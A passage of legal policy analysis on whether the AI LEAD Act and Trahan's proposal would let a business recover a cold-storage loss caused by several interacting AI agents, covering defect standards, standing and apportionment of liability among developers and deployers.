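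The rival might recover its loss under the AI LEAD Act if it could show that one of the agents was defective. Its best argument would be that a safer agent would have ignored any reply from the store more than an hour old. If that was a reasonable design for a foreseeable risk, the rival might succeed even though the firms had tested their agents thoroughly. If no such design was available, each developer could say that its product wasn't defective, and the rival would get nothing.

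The rival would face another obstacle because it is a company. The bill's headings mention harm to businesses, but it lists only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals as those who may sue. An incorporated wholesaler might therefore be unable to sue, although a sole trader apparently could.

The bill makes a developer and a deployer who share fault each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Liability for a portion is the opposite of ordinary joint and several liability, so if nobody can divide the loss from the spoiled food into portions, a court would have to guess which meaning Congress intended. The clause also doesn't explain how several developers should share a loss when their products interact.

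Trahan's approach comes closest to covering the cold-storage loss, because developers could not avoid liability by showing that they had been careful. But a rule that developers pay for harm their agents cause still needs a way to divide the loss when three agents cause it together. Dividing it equally could weaken each developer's reason to take care, as in the two-firm example. The rule would also make developers pay when the firms running the agents had decided to connect them. To cover harm from interacting agents properly, the draft would need to make those firms liable too, let victims recover in full from any of them, and assign a larger share to any firm that had been careless.
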